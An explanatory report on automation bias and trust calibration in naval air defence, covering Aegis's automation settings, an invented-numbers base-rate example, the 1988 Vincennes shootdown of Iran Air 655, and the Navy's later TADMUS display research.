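# How naval and air crews trust, distrust and use automated advice in decisions to fire

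## How a decision to fire is made, and what it means to trust the machine's advice

A modern warship defends itself against aircraft and missiles with radars, radio receivers, missiles and guns, and with software that connects them. The software detects objects in the air, keeps a record of each one, suggests what it is, ranks the dangerous ones and proposes a weapon. A decision-support system is software like this, which gathers, interprets or ranks information, or recommends an action, for a person who then decides. Missile batteries on land, fighter aircraft and air command centres use such systems too. The best-known example at sea is Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, though one of its settings goes beyond support by letting the software fire unless somebody stops it.

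Crews sometimes follow these systems' advice, sometimes overrule it and, under pressure, sometimes misread it. Whether they are right to follow it depends on how good the advice is at that moment, which they usually can't check directly. Before looking at any particular shooting, it helps to know what the machine does in an engagement and what people do.

### From detection to the order to fire

The crew of an Aegis ship fights from the combat information center, where the watch team sits at consoles and builds a picture of the contacts around the ship, and where the captain, or an officer acting for the captain, decides whether to fire. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, interviewed five specialists with five to fifteen years in naval air defence, then modelled in software an eleven-member team on the cruiser that runs air defence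 for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. They divide the team's work into detecting a contact, classifying it and acting on it. A US Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides the work more finely, adding steps for matching a weapon to the threat and assessing the result after the shot.

In one scenario, an aircraft leaves an airfield on an unfriendly coast and heads towards the carrier without announcing itself. The cruiser's radar picks up an echo, and the combat system opens a track, which is its record of one detected object. The track includes a number, position, course, speed, height and, in time, an identity. A sailor called the radar systems controller runs the radar. Another sailor runs a receiver that detects the aircraft's own radar, and a computer compares the signal with a stored library and lists the types of aircraft that might carry that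 kind of radar. The receiver gives the signal's direction but not its distance, so the operator has to judge which track the signal belongs to.

Other ships and aircraft may see the same contact from a better angle. Link 16, a radio data network, lets them share positions, identities and orders, so a ship can display an aircraft that its own radar has not detected. One member of the team spends nearly all their time maintaining this shared picture. A wrong identity entered on one ship can therefore appear on the others' displays.

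The hard part of the decision is identifying the aircraft. IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. Airliners answer in civil modes, which give an air traffic control code and a height, while an encrypted military mode separates friendly forces from everybody else. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed or hold the wrong code, and if the ship's own equipment has broken down, it will receive no replies from any aircraft. The identification supervisor sends the challenges and, when ordered, calls the aircraft by radio to ask who it is or to warn it off.

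Then somebody has to judge how dangerous the contact is. Calfee and Rowe modelled this judgement as a sum of points for a closing course, speed, height, radar signal, place of origin and IFF mode. The total puts the contact in a category. The boundaries between categories, which they took from their specialists and from naval practice, move with the declared threat level. In their model a contact with a score of 460 is neutral when the threat level is white, suspect when it is yellow and hostile when it is red. The weights change with the threat level as well, so the same aircraft's score would also change. The label on the screen therefore depends partly on how dangerous people thought the situation was before the aircraft took off.

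When a contact looks hostile, the next step is to assign it to a particular weapon. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* calls this threat-to-weapon pairing, and the combat system can do it in manual, semiautomatic or automatic mode. In the manual and semiautomatic modes, the result is a recommendation. In the team that Calfee and Rowe describe, the force tactical action officer controls air defence for the whole group and has the main say over both the contact's classification and the release of weapons. The missile systems supervisor fires on orders.

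The specialists proposed that a cautious officer takes up to 30 seconds to reach a decision and an aggressive one up to 10. A missile at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles in a minute, so it can come more than three nautical miles closer in the extra time the cautious officer takes.

The officer's performance also varies. When Calfee and Rowe varied the tactical action officer's fatigue from lowest to highest in a simulation, that officer's error rate changed by 67% on average. Varying the condition of the ship's radar changed it by only 15%. These figures depend on assumptions supplied by experienced sailors, not on measurements of a real crew. Still, nine specialists who reviewed the simulated effect of the officer's fatigue rated its realism 5.56 out of 7. A plan that relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes should allow for how tired that person may be.

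### The four Aegis settings

The crew's settings determine how much of this sequence the software carries out. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists four Aegis settings in a table. "SM" in the third stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon.

| Setting | What the software does | What a person does |
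|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track's location, speed, IFF result and electronic emissions | Weighs these and labels the track, for example friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification rules | Sends IFF challenges within a chosen area, labels tracks, and removes tracks that fit the criteria for false ones | Chooses which of these three rules to switch on |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Fires by hand |
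| Auto-Special | Fires on threats that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

The degree of automation rises down the table, from a machine that displays data, to one that interprets it and recommends an action, to one that acts. The settings are not mutually exclusive, since sailors can still identify a track by hand while the system is in an automatic mode. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified people take part in identifying a track during an Aegis air engagement.

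The Navy calls the automatic rules doctrine. People enter it by hand to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions, as *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes. So even under Auto-Special, somebody has decided to fire, but they decided earlier, perhaps hours earlier, and about a kind of object rather than the one now approaching. Calfee and Rowe explain that a fast anti-ship missile that appears very close to the ship leaves no time for eleven people to talk, and that the automatic response reduces both the delay and the errors people make in a hurry. But something that merely resembles such a missile can also meet the parameters, and the crew then has seconds to notice and object.

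The second row shows a less obvious risk. The rule that removes false tracks is meant to clear weather clutter off the display, because a crowded display is itself a danger. But if the rule ever removes a real aircraft, that aircraft is missing from the display, so the crew has no wrong label to question.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of mistake

Trust here means a person's expectation that a system will do its job in a given situation. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines it similarly, as the human's confidence in the reliability of the system's conclusions and in its ability to perform its tasks. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, whatever they say they feel about it. An officer who complains about the identification software for a whole deployment, then fires on its label without checking anything, has low trust and high reliance. Studies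 that ask people how much they trust a machine can therefore give different results from studies that record whether they take its advice, even for the same person.

A crew's trust in an automated system should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A radar that works very well over open ocean may deserve less trust near a mountainous coast. An identification rule written for war may also deserve less trust when the ship is sailing under an airline route.

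People who trust a machine too much show automation bias, which means they follow its output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A flight-simulator experiment that Konaev and colleagues describe tested 25 pilots for both. An automated alert warned of an engine fire while every other engine reading stayed normal, and all 25 shut the engine down. Pilots train to act on a fire warning at once, so it is hard to say how much of their response came from trust in the machine and how much from training. The pilots also missed 55% of the wrongly loaded data and other automation failures, and the more experienced ones were less likely to spot them. These omissions are perhaps more worrying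 for a warship, where much of the work is watching screens that show nothing wrong for hours.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give a machine's advice less weight than equally good advice from a person. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better, and that people lose confidence quickly when a machine errs, particularly early on. This seems to be partly because they expect too much at the start. After the first visible error, they trust the system less than its record warrants.

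Some distrust of automated advice is aversion, a prejudice that training ought to remove, but distrust is an error only when the advice warranted more trust. A sailor is right to disbelieve software that is wrong, and if the sailor has a reason for doing so (the IFF has been failing all week, say), this is calibrated trust. Either too little or too much trust can lead to a wrong decision to fire. Kahn and colleagues recount that the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although Aegis correctly showed it climbing, while Patriot crews on land fired on allied aircraft in 2003 that their system had misclassified. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have been bad advice in one of those cases.

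Transparency, which means how much a display shows of the evidence, reasoning and uncertainty behind a machine's advice, may help crews judge that advice. The findings are mixed. In simulated infantry trials that Konaev and colleagues review, people understood a robotic load-carrier best when it displayed its intentions, its logic and the likely outcome, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further. Other studies found that people considered machines more trustworthy when the machines displayed uncertainty, and that displaying it could improve the joint performance of human and machine. Detail also takes time to read. Higher trust is an odd measure of success for a display that advises on firing missiles, because a good display should sometimes make the crew trust the advice less.

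Training is the other common answer. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of whom are serving US officers, want operators to learn about their own habits of trust as well as the machine's limits, and want commanders to monitor the operators as well as the software. Most of their evidence comes from civilian life, such as drivers who went faster and followed closer once they had anti-lock brakes. Naval crews could plausibly relax around safety equipment too, but driving a car is very different from working in a combat information center. Konaev and colleagues note that training can make people less complacent, because they learn how often the system fails, or more dependent on it, because they get used to it. The result seems to depend largely on whether the machine ever fails during the exercises.

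### A worked example with invented numbers

Even a careful crew with good software can badly misjudge how much to trust a warning. The figures that follow are invented and do not describe any real system.

Over some period a ship follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile. A classifier, software that sorts tracks into hostile and not hostile, catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. That sounds like an excellent machine. It flags 4.75 hostile tracks on average (95% of 5) and 19.9 harmless ones (2% of 995), about 25 in all. The chance that a flagged track is hostile is therefore

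4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 19.9) ≈ 19%.

When only 5 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, four out of five warnings are false. The classifier is wrong about only 2% of harmless aircraft, but harmless aircraft vastly outnumber hostile ones. The share of tracks that are hostile is the base rate, and people who hear "95% accurate" tend to forget it. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same classifier with the same error rates would be right in about 84% of its warnings. A crew should therefore trust a warning more during a major attack than on a peacetime patrol, even if the software hasn't changed.

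Now add an IFF check. Suppose that it clears 90% of the false alarms, because those aircraft send a valid friendly or civil reply, and that no hostile aircraft ever manages to fake one. About 2 false alarms remain beside the 4.75 real threats:

4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 1.99) ≈ 70%.

A flagged track that stays silent is now more likely hostile than not. Much of the crew's confidence comes from the silence, which is only informative while the equipment works. If the ship's IFF fails without anyone noticing, every aircraft seems silent, the check clears nobody, and the chance that a flagged track is hostile drops back to 19%. The crew still believes it is 70%, because the display looks the same as before. Over all 1,000 tracks, a failed check would leave about 25 suspicious contacts instead of 7, and someone keeping count might wonder why, but a crew facing one contact at night has no such count to alert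 them.

If the crew think there is even a one-in-ten chance that the IFF is down, the figure falls to about 56%, and at even odds it falls to about 30%. The calculation also assumes that the classifier did not use IFF. The Aegis identification rules do use it, along with location, speed and course, so a sailor who takes the missing reply as further confirmation of a hostile label may be counting the same evidence twice.

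Whether to fire depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely the contact is to be hostile. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that a hostile aircraft left alone will certainly hit the ship and that a missile never misses. Then firing at a contact with a 19% chance of being hostile makes sense only to someone who considers a hit on the ship more than about four times as bad as the loss of an innocent aircraft. At 70%, firing makes sense even to someone who considers a hit on the ship half as bad. A fault that gives no warning can therefore raise the estimate enough to make a crew fire, even though their judgment of how bad each loss would be has not changed.

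A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and advises getting as many aircraft as possible onto the contact to identify it. If there is no time for this and the contact has not replied correctly, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The warning is sound, but the rule treats silence as proof when the crew is least able to check it. A ship that waits may be lost, which is a reason to follow the rule, but that risk does not make the silent aircraft any more likely to be hostile. A less risky protection is to test the equipment before an emergency by challenging a friendly aircraft whose position the crew already knows from another source. If that aircraft does not answer either, an unknown aircraft's silence is very weak evidence that it is hostile.

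## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner, an Airbus A300, had left Bandar Abbas in southern Iran for Dubai seven minutes earlier. The cruiser's crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Vincennes was one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system. The ship's tapes recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting the IFF code that air traffic control had given it.

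Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. General George Crist, the regional commander, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then reviewed his findings and attached their own comments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, also investigated, but relied largely on American data. Iran complained in its *Memorial* (1990), a pleading at the International Court of Justice, that ICAO had not confirmed, or could not confirm, most of this data, and that the public version of the Fogarty report had hundreds of deletions. Iran was suing the United States,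 but the complaint seems fair.

### The seven minutes

Iranian gunboats had fired on Vincennes's helicopter, and at 0643 GMT the cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on the gunboats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Its route led almost straight towards the cruiser.

At 0650 the identification supervisor announced an IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and another sailor put the label "F-14" on the large display. An air-warfare adviser beside the captain, Will Rogers, told the task force commander that Vincennes would engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but wanted a warning first. The crew sent several and got no reply. Rogers still let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles because the crew had not detected a fighter's radar. He turned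 the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away, roughly 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

The table sets the tapes beside the crew's reports and recollections, all from the US Department of Defense report. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What the Aegis tapes recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles; IFF Mode III, code 6760 | "Unknown, assumed enemy"; Mode III, code 6675 |
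| 0650 | 34 miles; 6,160 feet; 334 knots; still only Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100; possible F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 miles; 7,000 feet | Inbound F-14; one officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| 0652 | 22 miles; 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet (one operator); start of a descent between 25 and 20 miles (another) |
| 0653 | 16 miles; 11,230 feet; 371 knots | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, then a descent |
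| 0654, launch | 10 miles; 12,950 feet; 385 knots | 10,000 feet and descending (one operator); 7,800 feet (another) |
| 0654, impact | 8 miles; 13,500 feet; 383 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots (the ship's message that afternoon) |

Much of the right-hand column is testimony that Fogarty's team gathered days later. The tapes also did not record what Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer had selected on their consoles, so nobody can say which figures were displayed to them.

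Rogers heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The crew's radio warnings to the aircraft also gave rising altitudes as it climbed, from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. According to Crowe, the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

### Why the crew believed in an F-14

The identification supervisor had two sources of IFF information. The Aegis track record tied each reply to a particular aircraft, and its record for the airliner held only Mode III replies with the code 6760 from take-off to impact. A separate box, the remote control indicator, displayed replies from whatever area the operator had pointed it at. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which pointed the box at the airfield. The airliner's symbol moved across the screen as it flew on, but the supervisor had to move the box's coverage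 area by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds.

Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, an effect called ducting. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the ship's challenge, and that the supervisor attributed its reply to the airliner. The reply was in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and American intelligence had linked its code, 1100, to Iranian F-14s.

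This is a plausible reconstruction, but nobody identified the aircraft that replied. Fogarty also mentions a different Iranian aircraft that was sending Mode I, code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode II, code 1100. That aircraft took off at about the time of the missile launch, four minutes after the F-14 label first appeared, so it can't have caused the label, though it might have confused the crew's memories.

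Crowe thought the IFF mistake made little difference. He argued that without it the contact would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and that the lack of a military code would not have cleared it, since Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships in April had sent no IFF replies. He was right that an attacker can use a civil code or stay silent, but the F-14 label seems to have stopped people from looking further. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped track contacts, challenged the aircraft again after the Mode II report and received only Mode III, yet he still believed it was an F-14.

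The crew had reasons to expect an Iranian air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and another American ship had warned one away the day before. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during the last big surface fight, in April, and an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was well placed to direct an attack. When Vincennes challenged the patrol aircraft by radio, it answered that it was on a search mission and would stay away, which may have made Flight 655's silence more suspicious.

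The crew also remembered USS Stark, an American frigate that an Iraqi jet had hit by mistake in May 1987. The Navy afterward revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty lists the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision, though no one can measure how much it influenced him.

Recent experience also gave sailors reason to expect a challenged aircraft to be military. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But these figures covered only aircraft that had already worried someone. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the region's airspace, and the ships had challenged almost none of them.

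Several other pieces of evidence were weaker than they looked in the combat information center:

- **Silence.** Vincennes sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. Fogarty thought that the pilots, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, were probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency. ICAO found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*, and that Vincennes could not hear the pilots talking to air traffic control.
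- **Route.** The airliner was 3.37 miles from the centre of an airway that extended ten miles to each side. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centreline and thought the deviation unusual. The large display drew the whole airway as a single line.
- **Timetable.** The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the track appeared, but Flight 655 should have left at 0620. The Islamic Republic of Iran argued that the crew therefore knew that the flight had not yet passed and should have been expecting it. That is a sensible inference for somebody with time to study a timetable.

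### How the crew came to report a descent

The tactical information coordinator was the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. He gave them over an internal voice circuit whenever there was a gap in the talk, and towards the end he was shouting. Crist could not explain the reports from the coordinator's console, which would have shown the altitude increasing.

A change of track number may have misled somebody. Vincennes first shared Flight 655's position over Link 11, a radio data network, as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. At 0652 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so anyone who used it would have read the wrong aircraft's figures. The speed is very close to the 445 knots that the crew reported, although a single height reading can't show whether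 the other aircraft was descending. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the network because two aircraft never shared the number 4131. An operator could still have looked up 4474 by mistake, but the timeline records only that one five-second look, and nothing connects it to the coordinator.

Fogarty suggested a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused range with altitude on his text display. According to Crist, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. If someone mistook miles for thousands of feet, an aircraft closing from 11 miles to 10 and then to 9 would appear to descend at exactly that rate. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at a range of 10 miles. These figures fit Fogarty's explanation well but don't prove it.

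The figure of 7,800 feet was probably the airliner's altitude as it fell after being hit. Fogarty found that it passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, and that the ship's air controller supervisor had assigned the figure to an earlier time. Other sailors also remembered the figure from before the launch. Some of the testimony about a descent therefore seems to reflect what they saw afterwards, so it is a poor guide to what they told Rogers at the time.

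The surface fight made mistakes harder to catch. At 0650 one of the ship's two main guns jammed with a round inside. To keep the other gun pointed at the gunboats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the combat information center. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that its quality dropped, and the team had to switch between two circuits. Rogers kept his display on the boats, which he considered the more urgent danger, and relied on others to tell him about the aircraft.

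Rogers had also rearranged the watch team for the Gulf. He moved an experienced air-warfare officer to the seat beside him as his adviser, and a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying took over as the ship's own air-defence coordinator. The adviser had to evaluate the aircraft while handling radio reports to the task force commander. Fogarty concluded that the tactical information coordinator saw the new officer as weak and began to act as a leader himself. As a result, others followed the tactical information coordinator, who had the aircraft's height wrong, and neither officer corrected him.

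### Scenario fulfilment

The testimony conflicted so sharply with the tapes that Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice. A psychiatrist and a physiologist, whose names were deleted from the published report, arrived after the formal hearing had closed. They proposed that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the coordinator's behaviour.

They proposed that people who are convinced a certain sequence of events is under way unconsciously fit new information into it and reject what doesn't fit. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 that had taken off during a battle, was flying towards the ship and was ignoring warnings. On this account, he expected an attack next and so perceived the aircraft as descending. Stress and fatigue would make such a misperception more likely.

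The best evidence for the idea is that the crew's errors about the IFF mode, height and speed all made the aircraft seem more like an attacking fighter. Careless misreadings would presumably have made it look harmless sometimes.

The doctors were explaining a single morning's events in hindsight, and they offered the idea tentatively, writing, as Crist quotes them, that it "could seem as applying in this case." The idea does not explain where the wrong numbers came from, and it did not apply to everyone. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also had enough doubt to hold his fire at 20 miles. Confusing range with height could have produced the false number, while the expectation of an attack stopped people from questioning it.

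Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, and he issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for passing it on unchecked. Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have settled the matter in the time left, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation. I would side with Crist on timing alone, but a stronger reason is that Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

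### Was the machine right and the crew wrong?

Within weeks, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the operators had been blamed, not Aegis. Fogarty gave this simple account some support, judging that the system had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

The tapes do not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis held a height, a course, a speed and a Mode III code. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, and American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use it. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Sailors had assigned the track's identities, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The crew therefore did not overrule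 an automated identification of the aircraft as civilian, although Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation.

The evidence that the crew distrusted the automated data is also thin. The air-warfare adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and said of their reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." He relied on those reports over the data on his console, but he did not say he thought the data unreliable. The F-14 label also began with a machine reading that the crew accepted too readily.

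Critics of the displays have a better case. The large screens in front of Rogers could show a track's position, course, speed and identity, plus a typed label of up to 24 characters, but not its current height. The false label "F-14" was therefore on the large screen, while the correct height was on small text readouts at individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his readout because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

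Crist replied that a quick look at the readout would have shown the adviser that the aircraft was climbing, which is only partly true. The readout gave the height as a number, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling. Between 16 and 12 miles the airliner climbed at roughly 1,800 feet a minute, so the number would have risen by about 300 feet during a ten-second look. The adviser could not have seen the climb in a single glance, but should still have looked, because a reading of nearly 13,000 feet would have shown that any call of 10,000 was wrong. Several operators had read the height more or less correctly from the same kind of readout a minute or two earlier, so the design did not make the mistake inevitable.

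Fogarty recommended an option to show height on the large screens, and a way to make the IFF box's listening area follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy later began a research programme on displays and team training.

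The crew of USS Sides, a frigate without Aegis about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft differently. They had heard Vincennes call it an F-14 and had pointed a fire-control radar at it early on. But they read a civil code and a height of about 11,000 feet, and at least two of them took it for a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular service. One observer recalled people in the ship's combat information center yelling that it was a commercial aircraft. The captain of Sides decided it was no threat and turned his attention to the patrol aircraft in the west. He cited its course relative to his ship, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

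His judgment shows that a trained crew could read the evidence correctly that morning, even after hearing the F-14 label. But his decision was easier, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. The published timeline records no message from Sides passing his assessment to Vincennes.

Iran's lawyers denied that the American ships had misidentified the airliner. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the adviser reported an F-14 to the task force commander about three minutes before the launch. In a resolution of March 1989, ICAO's governing council called the destruction accidental and attributed it to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". The resolution is reproduced in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

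The crew misread the information they had, and poor design contributed. The IFF equipment kept receiving signals from the airfield after the airliner had left, and the large screens showed the label the crew had given the aircraft but not its altitude. With the watch team divided and a surface fight under way, nobody was free to check. Distrust of Aegis explains very little of this. Telling the air-warfare adviser to trust the system more would probably not have helped, because the reports he believed came from sailors at its consoles.

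## The US Navy's redesign of displays and team training after 1988

The Vincennes shootdown led to a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the Office of Naval Research sponsored through the 1990s. Researchers in San Diego built new displays for a ship's captain and its tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf, while a group in Orlando worked on training for the whole watch team. Joan Johnston, one of the Orlando psychologists, explains in The Human Behavior Podcast's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston* that the programme's definition of stress included information overload and intense time pressure, so even a calm officer with too many contacts to follow was under stress.

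### How captains judge a contact

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe how captains and tactical action officers work out what is happening around the ship. In 87% of the information exchanges that served this purpose, the officers were matching features, or comparing a contact's behaviour with patterns they had met before. For example, they would treat an aircraft as an airliner if it cruised along an airway and sent a civil code. In another 12%, they were building a story to explain facts that fitted no familiar pattern. In 94% of cases, they chose what to do by recognising a tactic that the rules of engagement prescribed for the situation. In the other 6%, they worked out a more general strategy from experience.

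These percentages are based on the number of exchanges and don't measure the importance of the decisions. Crews rarely build a story to explain a contact because most contacts are ordinary, but they are most likely to misjudge the contacts that need one.

The programme also ran experienced teams through difficult simulated missions with the Navy's existing displays. Most of their errors resembled those Fogarty's investigators had found. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or misremembered which aircraft they had already warned. Some kept their first judgement of a contact despite later information, or judged it by old, irrelevant intelligence.

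Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the documented errors were omissions, in which teams failed to take defensive measures or to do what the rules of engagement required. A display that only made crews slower to fire would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved.

### The prototype, panel by panel

The San Diego group decided to automate very little. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which gives an instruction without reasons, from a status display, which shows what is known about the situation. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage. The software did assess whether each track was a threat and rank the tracks by urgency, but officers could look up the reasons for its assessment.

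The version that officers tested had six panels.

| Panel | What it displayed | Error it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Bearing, range, course, speed and height, with clear labels, and the software's verdict of threat or non-threat | Misreading or forgetting a figure |
| Track history, later called track profile | A plot of the aircraft's height and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Misremembering earlier values, such as taking a climb for a descent |
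| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, marking the earliest and latest range at which it would work | Forgetting an action or taking it too late |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for the current identity, evidence against it, and assumptions | Clinging to the first explanation; firing on friendly or neutral aircraft |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares marking which of eight readings fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Matching a contact to the wrong pattern |
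| Track priority list and alerts | Ten contacts in order of urgency, with the next action and latest alert for each | Fixing on one contact and missing another |

The track history panel dealt most directly with what went wrong on Vincennes. It plotted an aircraft's altitude as a line that rose as the aircraft climbed, so an officer no longer had to remember earlier altitudes. The designers expected this to help most under stress, when short-term memory gets worse.

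The response manager sat below the plot and used the same range scale. As the aircraft approached, a pointer moved along the scale past bars for actions such as warning the aircraft, informing a senior commander or jamming its radar. The officer could see that an action was recommended because the aircraft had come within the range where that action would work. Colours marked the actions already taken. Hutchins and colleagues did not want officers to fall into a "checklist mentality", but a list of actions with deadlines is close to a checklist.

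The basis for assessment panel sorted the available data into evidence for and against a given verdict, such as that the contact was a threat. It then listed what an officer would have to assume to accept the verdict, for example that the aircraft was carrying a weapon. With the assumptions on screen, the captain could check them, perhaps by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The panel also showed which data were missing. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which Army intelligence analysts were less prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, when displays made uncertainty explicit.

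On Vincennes, a panel like this would presumably have listed the airliner's climb and civil code as evidence against an attack. It would also have listed the stray military reply from the airfield as evidence for a threat if the crew had entered it under the airliner's track. Laying out the evidence helps people weigh it, but the software can't detect that an item belongs to a different aircraft unless something in the data shows this.

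### What changed in the simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information center. After practising on two other scenarios, each team completed four test scenarios, two with the standard displays alone and two with the prototype added, in an order that varied between teams. The test scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with a large number of contacts in a short time, many of them ambiguous.

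The researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no significant difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious on any display. The teams were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat when they used the prototype.

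The teams talked less with the prototype, and in particular exchanged less sensor data by voice. About a fifth of all their talk was clarification. With the prototype, a smaller share of this clarification concerned speed, height and electronic signals, which the new panels displayed. There was no such fall in questions about where a track was on the map or how an aircraft had responded to a warning, which the panels did not display. This difference suggests that the officers were using the information on the new screens and not just trying harder because they had been given something new.

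The prototype did not change who talked to whom, and the share of talk about critical contacts rose, but not significantly. The prototype also did not change how many aircraft the teams warned or illuminated with fire-control radar, although the researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would take these provocative steps later. Some experts argued that holding back could be the right choice near a coast. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the display had no effect on warnings.

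The biggest gap in the published results is the lack of any count of innocent aircraft fired on. The claim that the evidence panel would prevent such shootings rests on its reasoning and on the officers' high ratings. The officers gave the whole prototype 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness, and observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it in 66% of checks. But they mostly looked at the upper panels, which suited quick decisions. They rated the evidence panel as a substantial help when the data conflicted and there was time to read it, which is a serious restriction in a seven-minute emergency.

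The researchers also lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the gains could just as easily have come from clearer labels as from the display of counter-evidence. The comparison to normal values was unpopular, and Morrison and colleagues dropped it from the next version. The officers asked for a map joined to the panels and to be able to override the software's priorities and threat assessments. An override lets officers act on their doubts about the software, whether or not those doubts are well founded.

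### When the list of options changes the order

In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, St. John (1998) ran a separate test of one panel, the response manager, to see whether it affected what officers ordered. A simple version of the theory behind the prototype predicts that it would not, because an expert who recognises a situation already knows the response.

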